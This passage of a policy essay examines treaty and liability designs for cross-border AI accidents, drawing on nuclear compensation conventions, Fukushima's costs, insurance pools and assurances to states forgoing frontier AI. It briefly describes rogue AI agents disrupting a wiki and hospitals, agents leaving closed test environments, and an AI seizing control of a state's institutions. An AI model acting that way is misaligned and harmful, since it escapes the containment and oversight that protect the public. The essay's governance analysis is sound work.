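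These dates assume that a weekly check works. OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs, too many for people to read, so the company would have needed software to pick out the suspicious ones. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. The United States could reasonably say that a good check might have missed the OpenAI incident too, and the two governments would then have had to argue about what counted as a proper check.

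The German wiki is a harder test. Anyone could edit the site, so the agents did not enter a private system, but their 15,000 unwanted edits disrupted a service. The edits went on for weeks, and a weekly check in May or June should have detected them. Germany might then have been able to tell the moderator whose agents they were while the moderator was still deleting pages.

According to Reuters' sources, however, OpenAI officials knew for weeks and said nothing. If so, the US government might have had no warning to pass on. Germany could have used the fifth point, but few governments would send an official inquiry about a hobby site for programmers. If Germany had sent one in late August, when the outside researchers found the edits, the answer would have been due at about the time the newspapers had the story.

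A company could therefore defeat the clause by staying silent, unless its own government punished it for doing so. That is why the second point says that a party must "ensure" that it hears of an incident. Germany would want this to be an obligation of result, so that if OpenAI hid an incident, the United States would be in breach even if its laws had required OpenAI to report it. The United States would probably offer only to pass such a law and enforce it with reasonable care.

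## Could nuclear-style compensation cover AI accidents?

In the 1960s, governments agreed that the company running a nuclear plant should be the first to pay the victims of an accident, and that public money could cover some of the rest. A similar scheme for AI could probably pay for an accident like the three-day hospital outage, with less argument than a negligence lawsuit. But it would leave most of the damage from a very large accident unpaid unless a government stepped in, as Japan's did after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

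### How the nuclear rules work

Suppose a reactor in state A releases radioactive material that ruins a farmer's crops in state B, and both states belong to the same nuclear liability convention. Liability is strict, so the farmer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The operator can avoid paying only in narrow cases such as war.

The farmer also does not have to find out whether a faulty valve or a bad design caused the accident. Channelling makes the operator the only party victims can sue, so the companies that designed and supplied the reactor do not each need insurance against the same disaster.

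Claims go to the courts of A, where the accident happened. *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, presents this as a way to stop claimants looking for the friendliest court. A single court can also divide limited money fairly, whereas with several courts the first winners might take everything. The court must not treat the farmer worse than A's own citizens. The farmer generally has ten years to sue, but the revised conventions allow 30 years for death and injury, because some cancers take decades to appear.

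In return, A may cap the operator's liability. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, normally up to the cap, and public money may provide further compensation. The UK government's *Nuclear third party liability for advanced nuclear technologies* defends this arrangement on the grounds that victims need only prove harm, while the cap encourages investment and lets operators get insurance.

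### Who belongs to which convention?

The amounts and membership vary widely. The table's amounts are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund accounting unit worth about $1.40 in April 2026.

| Treaty | Members | Minimum for the operator | Public money on top |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Paris Convention (1960, revised 2004) | 16 | €700 million | None |
| Brussels Supplementary Convention (1963, revised 2004) | 13, all also in Paris | As in Paris | A tops up to €1.2 billion, then all members add €300 million |
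| Vienna Convention (1963) | 48 | $5 million in 1963 dollars | None |
| Vienna Convention as amended in 1997 | 17 | SDR 300 million, part of which A may pay | None |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (1997) | 12 | SDR 300 million, part of which A may pay | All members add about SDR 118 million |

The count for the original Vienna Convention comes from Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* (2026). The convention's $5 million minimum is hard to interpret because the convention defines the dollar by its 1963 price in gold. Read literally, the minimum is about 143,000 ounces of gold, worth $570 million at $4,000 an ounce. Mexico, a member, nevertheless lists a cap of 100 million pesos, which is a few million dollars. An AI treaty would need amounts that rise automatically with prices.

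The last treaty in the table, the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, has two features that would interest a forgoing state. Members pay into its fund mainly according to their reactor capacity, and the poorest states without reactors pay nothing. The convention also reserves half the fund for damage outside the country where the accident happened.

After Chernobyl, governments linked the Paris and Vienna conventions through a Joint Protocol, which treats members of each convention as members of the other. If a Ukrainian reactor failed today, a Swedish reindeer herder could claim from its operator because both countries have joined the protocol, but a Welsh sheep farmer could not, because Britain has signed the protocol but not ratified it. Ukraine caps the operator's liability at SDR 150 million, about $210 million, for all victims combined. If the reactor were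 in Russia, which has not ratified the protocol, the Swedish herder would have no claim under these conventions.

China belongs to none of the nuclear liability conventions. The United States has joined only the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, whose drafters made special allowance for American law. An AI treaty would have little value without both countries, and the nuclear record suggests that getting them into the same scheme would be hard.

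### What Fukushima cost

Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable without limit, but requires it to hold security of only ¥120 billion. By 31 July 2026 the operator of the Fukushima plant, TEPCO, had paid about ¥11,737 billion, according to TEPCO's *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026), a report on its compensation and recovery work:

11,737 ÷ 120 ≈ 98

At about ¥159 to the dollar, TEPCO paid $74 billion, nearly 100 times its financial security of $750 million. The total includes some ¥3,770 billion (about $24 billion) for decontamination. Without decontamination, the total is still about 66 times the security, and with everything TEPCO expects to pay in the end, it is about 115 times.

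Almost all the money came from a state-backed body. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) lists ¥188.9 billion from its indemnity contract with the government and ¥11,483 billion in grants from that body, so the contract supplied about 1.6% of the total. The government finances the grants, and TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies repay the money over time. In 2022 Japan's Board of Audit warned that repayment could take up to 42 years. Unlimited liability therefore helped victims mainly because the government advanced the money.

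The World Nuclear Association blames much of the bill on the government's decision to keep people away from areas with little contamination. Soviet officials said much the same about European food bans in 1986, and the Association may be partly right. But even if only a tenth of the payments were justified, that tenth would still have been nearly ten times the security.

Other countries' arrangements would also have fallen short. The largest sum for commercial power reactors in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) is the United States' $15.35 billion. Fukushima has cost nearly five times that amount, roughly 40 times the Paris and Brussels total, and about 126 times what the convention on supplementary compensation guarantees.

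### Who is the operator of an AI agent?

A reactor has one licensed operator, which controls the site for decades. One company may have trained the model behind the agent that disabled the hospitals, a second may have built it into a maintenance service and given it passwords, and a third may have rented out the servers. Tran describes finding the right party to hold liable in such a chain as "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible".

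That seems too pessimistic for the accidents of 2026, in which a developer or an outside tester was usually running the agent. The International Law Commission's test of effective control would often point to the developer too when a frontier model is working for a customer. Tran points out that the companies further down the chain are often start-ups, some in poorer countries, that could not absorb a large loss. A hospital in B would gain little from a right to sue a bankrupt start-up.

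Channelling makes only the operator liable, so another company can escape liability even if it was careless. Germany and Austria raised this objection while governments were drafting the Paris Convention. After the Fukushima accident, American sailors who had taken part in relief work off Japan filed suit in California against TEPCO, the plant's operator, and General Electric, which had designed reactors there. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. It left the claims against TEPCO to Japanese courts and applied Japanese law to the claims against General Electric. Under that law, only the operator could be liable.

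If an AI treaty copied this rule, a cloud company that ignored an urgent request to disconnect a server would owe nothing. The American nuclear scheme is a compromise in which victims may sue a supplier but the operator's insurance pays, so the money still comes from one source. An AI treaty could do the same, and let the developer recover its payment from a customer who had deliberately removed the safeguards.

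Open-weight models fit nuclear-style compensation worst, because the operator may be an unknown person who downloaded a copy and has no insurance. If the treaty made nobody else liable, victims would depend on an industry fund or a government for all of their compensation.

### Proving the cause and choosing a court

Even under strict liability, a victim must prove what caused the loss, and the best evidence is often in the developer's logs. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume causation in some cases and order companies to disclose such evidence, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again.

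A treaty could include a narrower presumption. If the victim's records point to a particular developer's system and the developer has lost or withheld its logs, the court would presume that the system caused the damage. This would give developers a strong reason to keep their logs.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require proof of fault. The victim must still show a defect, and only individuals can claim. A patient injured during the outage might be able to claim under it, but the hospital company could not recover the cost of its servers.

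The nuclear rule on courts is hard to apply to AI, because it is unclear where an accident "happens" when an agent trained in one country runs on servers in another and causes damage in a third. The developer's home state is probably the best choice, since the company's assets and documents are there, but victims abroad would prefer their own courts. The revised nuclear conventions make suing abroad easier by letting a government sue on behalf of residents who consent. Under a similar rule for AI, B could bring the claims of 50 hospitals in a single case.

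Time limits should cause less trouble. Most damage from an AI agent shows within days, though an intrusion can stay hidden for months, so a deadline of a few years from discovery would be enough. In its July report on payments, *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026), TEPCO promises not to reject claims merely because they are late, but victims of a smaller company could not count on such a promise.

### Can insurers price the risk?

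Insurers usually set premiums from past losses. AI has caused many small losses but no very large ones, so insurers can learn little from the record about a disaster. Tran notes that insurers at Lloyd's of London and elsewhere have begun to cover losses from generative AI, such as those from chatbots that invent facts. These losses are fairly easy to measure, and one customer's mistake need not affect another. But a fault in a widely used agent could hit thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers most want to avoid simultaneous losses like these.

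Insurers had almost no loss data for nuclear power either when the United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. American insurers formed pools to share the risk and covered only the first $50 million to $65 million. The federal government guaranteed a further amount above that. Since then the pools have paid a little over $150 million in claims and legal costs, nearly half of it for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Each operator now buys $500 million of cover per reactor site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million.

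A lack of data need not prevent insurers from offering a modest first layer of AI cover. Raising the amount of cover over time, as nuclear insurers did, would be harder. A reactor design lasts for decades, but developers replace their AI models every few months, and a good record with one model is only limited evidence about the next. Insurers would have to rely more on inspection, and charge extra if a company could not show that its test environments were closed and its agents monitored.

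The second American layer is more original. After an accident too large for the first layer, operators owe up to about $158 million for each reactor in the country, in annual instalments, or $14.85 billion across all 94. They pay nothing towards this layer until such an accident happens, but each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the industry.

Six large AI developers would each have to pay about $2.5 billion to raise the same amount. The richest could afford it, but an AI disaster might frighten investors and regulators everywhere, so the companies could lose much of their value just when they had to pay. Insurers may also withdraw when the risk looks highest, as TEPCO's insurance pool did in 2011. It refused to renew the company's cover, and TEPCO had to deposit the ¥120 billion itself.

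### What have people proposed?

Tran compares several ways of sharing losses across borders and concludes that AI will probably need a combination of strict liability, channelling, pooled funds and international risk-sharing. The paper deliberately does not design an institution. One of its most useful models is the scheme that compensated people in poorer countries who were injured by COVID-19 vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove fault or find a capable court at home, and a small charge on each dose helped finance the payments. A similar charge on the use of frontier models could build up an AI compensation fund before any accident.

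Tran is more doubtful about governments as guarantors, because vaccines benefited the public directly, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit. Tran finds more support for public money where a government took part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. By that standard, frontier states should probably contribute.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. If several developers contributed to a model, the victim could claim the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would settle the shares among themselves. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously, or use a contract to pass the cost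 to its customers. A developer that released open weights would be liable for foreseeable harm over the next five years.

Customers and cloud hosts would owe nothing under the bill, but victims could still sue them under other laws. This is less strict than nuclear channelling and gives hosts some reason to be careful.

The bill would apply to any model on sale in the state that passed it, even if the harm occurred elsewhere, so a victim in B, such as a hospital, could at least try to sue. But the harm would have to include 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill defines critical infrastructure as infrastructure vital to the United States or to the state itself, so disruption of a hospital network in Kenya would not count. The bill also covers only companies that have used more than about 10²⁶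 computing operations in a training run. That figure is in brackets so that each legislature can choose its own, and legislatures will need to lower it as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

The bill's largest gap is in how compensation would be funded. It doesn't cap damages, but it also doesn't require insurance or create a compensation fund. A developer with $4 billion in assets could owe $30 billion and pay at most $4 billion.

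Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, has called for governments to make AI companies buy insurance like that carried by nuclear operators. In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed a scheme close to the nuclear one, in which developers alone would be liable for accidents, regardless of fault and up to a set limit, and would have to carry insurance. For risks that no insurer would take, Trout suggested that the government insure developers itself and charge each a fee based on experts' estimates of the danger. Gabriel Weil would instead have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, while the company can still pay.

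The US government has so far favoured lawsuits over new rules for keeping AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt current US law covers rogue agents, and that members of Congress are drafting bills.

### Do caps subsidise danger?

Critics of caps on nuclear liability argue that a company takes too little care if somebody else will pay for most of a disaster. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $30 billion of damage, and a safety measure costing $50 million a year would remove the risk. The expected damage is $300 million a year, so the measure is well worth buying. But if the law caps the developer's liability at $1 billion, the developer's expected cost is only $10 million a year, so it saves money by not buying the measure.

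Defenders of the cap answer that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. If the developer has $4 billion to lose, abolishing the legal limit raises its expected cost to $40 million a year, which is still less than the price of the measure. Liability alone would not make this company safe, with or without a cap, so a regulator would have to require the measure.

They also argue that without caps there would be neither insurance nor a treaty. The claim about insurance is doubtful, because Germany, Japan and Switzerland all combine unlimited liability with a fixed amount of compulsory security. An insurer needs a limit on its own policy, but the operator can still be liable for more. The World Nuclear Association itself reports that insurers have suggested a further $10 billion to $15 billion of catastrophe cover would be possible at a small cost per unit of electricity if the law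 defined nuclear damage more narrowly.

There is stronger evidence that caps on liability help states agree to treaties. Most nuclear states accepted conventions that offered caps, whereas no government has ratified the Lugano Convention on dangerous activities, which has no cap. However, the 2004 revision of the Paris Convention dropped the requirement for a maximum, and its members now include both states with caps and states with unlimited liability. A treaty on AI accidents could therefore fix the insurance and public contributions while letting each state decide whether to cap the remaining liability.

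The subsidy from a liability cap is hard to measure even for reactors. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the American arrangement was probably worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from new plants, but any such estimate depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody knows that likelihood for frontier AI, so nobody can say whether a cap would be a small subsidy to the industry or an enormous one. This is a good reason to leave the developer liable to the full extent of its assets and to charge it for any public guarantee.

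### A $30 billion accident

Suppose a developer in state A makes a faulty update to an agent that maintains payment and hospital systems. The agent corrupts records in three countries before anyone stops it. The damage comes to $12 billion in A, $12 billion in B and $6 billion in C. Of the three, only A is a frontier state. All three belong to an AI compensation treaty, and so does E, a frontier state the accident did not affect.

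The treaty's fund has three layers:

1. The developer provides $3 billion, made up of $1 billion from its insurers and $2 billion that it had to set aside.
2. Six frontier developers, including the one that caused the accident, pay $1.5 billion each, or $9 billion in all.
3. The frontier states pay $3 billion, of which A owes $2 billion and E owes $1 billion. Forgoing states pay nothing.

| Who pays | $ billion |
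|---|---:|
| The developer's insurers | 1.0 |
| The developer itself (2.0 + 1.5) | 3.5 |
| The five other developers | 7.5 |
| State A | 2.0 |
| State E | 1.0 |
| Total | 15.0 |

The first two layers hold $12 billion, so every victim receives 40 cents for each dollar of loss. The third layer follows the nuclear convention on supplementary compensation. Half of that layer's money goes to victims everywhere in proportion to their losses, and the other half goes only to victims outside A.

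| $ billion | Loss | From layers 1 and 2 | From layer 3 | Not covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| State A | 12.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| State B | 12.0 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| State C | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 30.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 |

The fund pays half the damage. This is generous by nuclear standards, since the amounts in the Convention on Supplementary Compensation would have covered about 2%. But if the six developers paid in annual instalments, as American reactor operators would, hospitals in B could wait years for part of the money unless A's government advanced it.

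If A's law caps the developer's liability at its contributions to the fund, victims can claim nothing more from the developer. If the law sets no such cap and the developer has another $6 billion, victims can claim that too, which would probably bankrupt the developer. The uncovered loss then falls from $15 billion to $9 billion, and B's share of it from $5.6 billion to about $3.4 billion.

Nobody would have a duty under this treaty to pay the last $9 billion. A's parliament could approve the money, as Congress might after an American reactor accident, but voters in A would have losses of their own and might object to paying for B's. If the accident were ten times as large, the same fund would cover only 5% of the damage. Against a loss of that size, B would have to rely on A's willingness to spend far more public money, or on A preventing the accident.

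## What would make an accident assurance credible to a state that gives up frontier AI?

If state B gives up frontier AI in return for assurances from state A, which continues, B would have to keep its side of the bargain first. Once B closes its frontier programme, its best engineers leave, and after a few years it cannot easily start again. A pays compensation only if there is an accident, perhaps many years later and under a different government. If A then refuses to pay, B has little left to withhold in response. B will therefore want promises that it can check in years without an accident, and penalties that do not depend on A's goodwill after one.

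*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on why the United States might share the benefits of AI with other countries, treats credibility as a key challenge for any such deal. The tools it suggests include international oversight, penalties agreed in advance, steps that either side can reverse, and escrow, in which a third party holds money until set conditions are met. Most of these would suit an accident assurance.

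### What A could sign

| Part | What A promises | How B checks | If A breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | To license frontier developers and require closed test environments, live monitoring and yearly outside audits | Audit reports, inspections and unannounced drills | A has 90 days to correct the fault, after which B may shut the developer out of its market |
| Warning | To notify B within fixed deadlines | Times in the developer's logs, compared afterwards | A owes a fixed sum for each day of delay |
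| Assistance | To make the developer stop the agent and hand over its logs within hours, free of charge | Emergency exercises twice a year | B may block the developer's services at once |
| Repair | To pay for B's losses up to an agreed limit, whether or not anyone was careless | The balance of a deposit held outside A | B draws on the deposit |

A promise of "reasonable care" would leave B roughly where the no-harm principle leaves it now. A list of required steps is better because A either took each step or did not. Costa Rica lost the case over its border road because it had skipped an assessment, and a list would give B several claims of that kind before any harm occurred. Martin and Kelly (2026) say in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Inspectors could also go beyond paperwork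 by running a drill in which a harmless agent tries to leave a closed test environment, to see whether the developer notices.

A fixed daily sum for late warnings would spare B from proving how much damage the delay caused. At $1 million a day, the United States would have owed Australia $75 million over the Medicare breach, counting from 28 June, when the notification clause proposed earlier would have required a warning. That is far more than the damage, so A would probably insist on a lower rate for minor incidents. The text would have to set the rate expressly, because compensation under the general law is not meant to punish.

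A would also need to consent in advance to B's right to block a developer's services. B could then block them without first proving that A had broken the law, which it must prove before taking countermeasures. B might hesitate to use the right if its own hospitals relied on that developer.

The deposit matters most for repair. A would pay B within, say, 60 days and recover what it could from the developer or an industry fund. If the two states disagreed about the amount, B could draw half from the deposit at once while a panel decided the rest. A would have to waive its immunity over the deposit, or courts might not release the money. The deposit should also increase over time because, as Patell and Guest point out, sums that look very large today might seem trivial if AI produces massive economic growth.

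If A refused to pay or hid a serious accident, B's last resort would be to resume its own development. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that a state could halt its programme without dismantling it. B might keep a small research group and some chips, under inspection. Keeping them would cost money and might look like preparation for cheating, but the researchers could also tell B's government whether to believe A's audit reports.

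### Treaty, declaration or unilateral promise?

Only a treaty binds both states to the exchange. It can include a clause that sends disputes to the ICJ or arbitration, and B should insist that the clause continue to cover any accident that happened before A left the treaty. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which could take years or never come.

The terms for leaving the agreement matter almost as much as the promises in it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the period would let a leading state respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. Four months would be much too short for B, which would need to rebuild a whole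 industry. A should have to give several years' notice, and B should be free to resume development on the day it receives that notice.

If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state generally cannot withdraw on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. But A might then plead a fundamental change of circumstances, which can end a treaty under strict conditions. Finke's likely example is a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the treaty's members. The plea covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, so B could weaken it by getting a clause into the treaty saying that the parties expect rivals to make progress.

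Governments could agree on a political declaration much faster, but it would create no legal duty. Ukraine's experience is a warning. It gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Britain, Russia and the United States promised to respect its borders in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The memorandum's legal force is disputed, and it provided for consultations but no court or penalty.

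The public commitments of late 2026 would give B little to rely on. The White House Accord contains no promises to other states, the US-Chinese channel for AI incidents links two frontier states, and the Manchester Compact is still a British plan. In October Jahangir reported a growing European debate about who should be responsible for harm that AI agents cause, including during testing.

The third form is a unilateral promise, like the one that bound France to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests. Under the court ruling in that case, the state must make the promise publicly and intend to be bound by it. The International Law Commission's Guiding Principles (2006) build on that ruling. A president, prime minister or foreign minister can make the promise, in speech or in writing, and other ministers may be able to do so within their own field.

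The promise must also be "clear and specific", and a court will read it narrowly if there is doubt about what it means. A statement that A "takes its responsibilities to other nations seriously" would therefore not bind A. A promise to pay up to $10 billion a year for damage abroad from AI systems developed or run on A's territory probably would, if A made clear that it was accepting a legal duty.

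The closest precedent to B's situation is discouraging. In April 1995 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states made statements about the security of countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission remarked that the content of the statements justified their doubts.

A better model is the declaration Egypt issued in 1957, after nationalising the Suez Canal, about how it would run the canal. The International Law Commission treats this as a promise to the whole international community. Egypt registered the declaration with the United Nations and accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over certain disputes about the canal. A could do the same for AI accidents without waiting for other states to agree on a treaty.

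A unilateral promise by A has two weaknesses. First, a court might decide that it isn't binding because A and B could easily have made a formal agreement instead. The ICJ relied partly on that reasoning when it declined to treat a statement by Mali's president as binding in a case between Burkina Faso and Mali. A's declaration should therefore say outright that it creates a legal obligation. Second, A cannot impose duties on B by its own declaration. B would have to accept them clearly or make a separate promise to forgo frontier AI.

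Under the Guiding Principles, a state cannot revoke such a promise arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the promise, so B should announce, before it closes its programme, that it is doing so because of A's promise. A fundamental change of circumstances can still justify revocation, as can the declaration's own terms, so B should not close its programme if those terms let A withdraw the declaration at any time.

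### Would A want to keep its promise?

A has more reason to keep a promise about accidents than a promise not to use its power against other states. Patell and Guest explain that a state with a decisive advantage in AI might gain so much by doing so that ordinary penalties would not deter it. A does not gain from an accident, and its own hospitals and banks are likely to be among the first victims because they use the same systems. On the worst accidents, *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) argues that preventing a rogue system is in every state's interest, whoever builds it.

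However, A does gain from skipping precautions, and it bears only part of the resulting harm. Suppose a precaution costs A $300 million a year and prevents $200 million of expected damage in A and another $200 million abroad. The precaution is worth its cost to the world as a whole but not to A alone. If A must pay for more than half of the foreign damage, the precaution becomes worth its cost to A too.

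Racing makes A less careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, both pause. If they think it less bad and are almost level, both race, even though each knows the race may end in catastrophe. In a middle case, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same.

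Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week safety check would use up about a fifth of that lead. A daily penalty for late warnings would hardly matter to a government that believed the lead would decide the balance of world power. The assurance will therefore probably work better for ordinary accidents than for those that a race makes more likely.

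Secrecy is another difficulty, because an honest warning may reveal what a new model can do or that the intelligence services were using it. A future government in A may also care less about foreign victims than the one that signed. Patell and Guest call this a type shift, a change in a state's intentions after it has made a promise. A new majority can repeal licensing laws more easily than it can take back money already deposited abroad.

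Finally, A may want to keep its promise but be unable to. If nobody knows how to control a system reliably, A can honestly promise only to test it, monitor it and not release it until the tests are good enough.

### What would the assurance be worth to B?

A simple formula shows what each part of the assurance could be worth:

expected uncompensated loss = p × L × (1 − c)

Here *p* is the chance of a serious accident in a given year, *L* is B's loss if it happens, and *c* is the share of that loss that B recovers. Suppose *p* is 1%, *L* is $50 billion and *c* is 10%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates.

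| Change | Calculation | B's expected loss a year |
|---|---|---:|
| None | 1% × $50 billion × 0.9 | $450 million |
| Prevention halves the chance | 0.5% × $50 billion × 0.9 | $225 million |
| Compensation rises to half | 1% × $50 billion × 0.5 | $250 million |
| Faster warning and help cut the loss by a fifth | 1% × $40 billion × 0.9 | $360 million |
| All three | 0.5% × $40 billion × 0.5 | $100 million |

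Halving the risk helps B slightly more than raising compensation to 50%, and as much as raising it to 55%. But B can check a bank balance much more easily than a probability. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without an accident is about 90%, compared with about 95% if A has halved the risk. B would therefore learn very little from ten years without an accident about whether A had kept its word.

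The averages also don't show how bad the year of the accident would be. B would bear $45 billion of the loss with 10% compensation and $25 billion with 50%. If B's national income were $200 billion a year, it would lose almost a quarter of a year's income in the first case and an eighth in the second. A cautious government might therefore prefer the compensation, even though its average value is a little lower.

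That preference makes sense only for losses that money can repair. Any fund has a limit, so *c* falls as the accident gets larger. The $15 billion fund that covered half of a $30 billion loss in the earlier example would cover only 0.5% of a $3 trillion loss. A disaster on that scale would probably also ruin the developers and damage A's economy, so even that money might not be paid.

In an irreversible catastrophe, *c* makes almost no difference. If an AI system killed much of B's population or took permanent control of its institutions, no payment could restore what B had lost. B's expected loss would then be *p* × *L*, and only prevention could reduce it.

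If this is B's main fear, it should ask for limits on what A may build. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid every party, including today's frontier states, from developing superintelligence. If A accepted and kept to it, the treaty would protect B better than any compensation, but it is a different bargain from one that lets A continue developing frontier AI.

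### Does A already owe this to everyone?

If states already owe one another the duty of care that Just Security describes, A would be offering B something it already has without giving up frontier AI. The best argument for an assurance is that B would find the existing duty very hard to enforce. An assurance could settle the disputes over software, seriousness and foreseeability in advance, name a court, and provide compensation even if A had been careful.

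The objection still holds for the parts of the package that repeat A's existing duties, and A should get no credit for those. B can test a draft by crossing out every sentence that only restates these duties. A good draft would still contain deadlines, inspections, payment regardless of fault and a deposit. If nothing remains, B should give up nothing in return. The text should also say that it does not reduce any state's rights. Otherwise, A might later argue that countries outside the agreement have no claim.

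Even a good assurance mainly reduces a danger that A itself creates, so B could reasonably treat it as a condition for agreeing and ask for a separate reward. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, describes a nuclear bargain in which states received the benefits of the technology and accepted checks that they used it only for peaceful purposes. For AI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, considers sharing resources, access and profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that benefit-sharing could attract states that are not at the forefront.

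*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that benefits alone would probably not persuade a state to give up something as important as its own advanced programme. It suggests the United States might also have to share power, for example by giving that state a say in how the United States uses its most advanced models. For B, a right to delay the release of a system that had failed its safety tests might be worth more than a larger fund.

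B may also be able to develop frontier AI jointly with other states. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models. For a state that could join, the assurance has to be better than a share in such a project. A small, poor state probably has no such choice. It gives up less by forgoing frontier AI but also has less to bargain with.

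### More than one frontier state

A can answer for its own companies but not for those of another frontier state, C. Suppose A and C each create a 1% yearly risk of the $50 billion accident. If compensation covers 10% of the damage, B's expected loss is about $900 million a year. If only A signs and halves its risk, that loss falls by a quarter, to $675 million, even though B has given up its whole programme.

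B could make its promise depend on both A and C signing, or give up its programme in stages as each one joins. After an accident of unknown origin, A and C might each blame the other while B waited for compensation. To prevent this delay, A and C could finance a joint pool that would pay B first and recover the money once investigators had identified the developer.

Some Americans would object that China would not keep such an agreement. NIPP (2026), a paper from a US defence think tank, argues that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent their enforcement, and that AI regulation would probably disadvantage the United States more than China. Tran also expects strategic mistrust to make liability agreements difficult. Equal deposits, paid before the agreement takes effect, would partly answer this concern because B would not need a Chinese or American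 court to release the money. The deposits would not ensure that either government inspected its companies honestly.

### Could compensation make accidents acceptable?

If A pays for accidents, it may start to treat the payments as an ordinary cost of progress. B's government might also grow used to the money and accept risks that its citizens would refuse. This danger is greatest when compensation is low. In the example above, A would expect to pay $50 million a year at 10% compensation and $250 million at 50%, so the higher rate gives it a stronger reason to invest in safety.

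The assurance can also require A to correct the fault even after paying full compensation, and can count a second accident with the same cause as a breach. For the few systems that could cause irreversible harm, it should not let A pay for accidents instead of preventing them. A would have to keep such a system from running until it had passed the agreed tests.

### Inspectors and secrets

A will worry that inspectors could steal model weights or learn how its military uses AI. An accident assurance would require inspections mainly in A, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives B only a limited precedent for that. Under the treaty, the states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states let inspectors into only the civilian sites that they choose to offer.

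*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes some checks that disclose little, such as registers of AI chips, random visits to data centres, and tamper-resistant cameras that do not show what the chips are computing. These would help establish where the computing power is and whether anyone has interfered with the equipment, but not whether a company monitors its AI agents during tests.

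Auditors must see the developer's test records to confirm that it has taken the required steps. A and B could jointly choose auditors from a third country, who could read the records in a secure room on A's territory. The auditors would tell B only whether the developer had taken each step and how it had performed in the drills. A could exclude military systems from these visits but not from its promises to warn, help and pay. If A refused access to anything else, the panel would presume that the developer had not taken the step in question.
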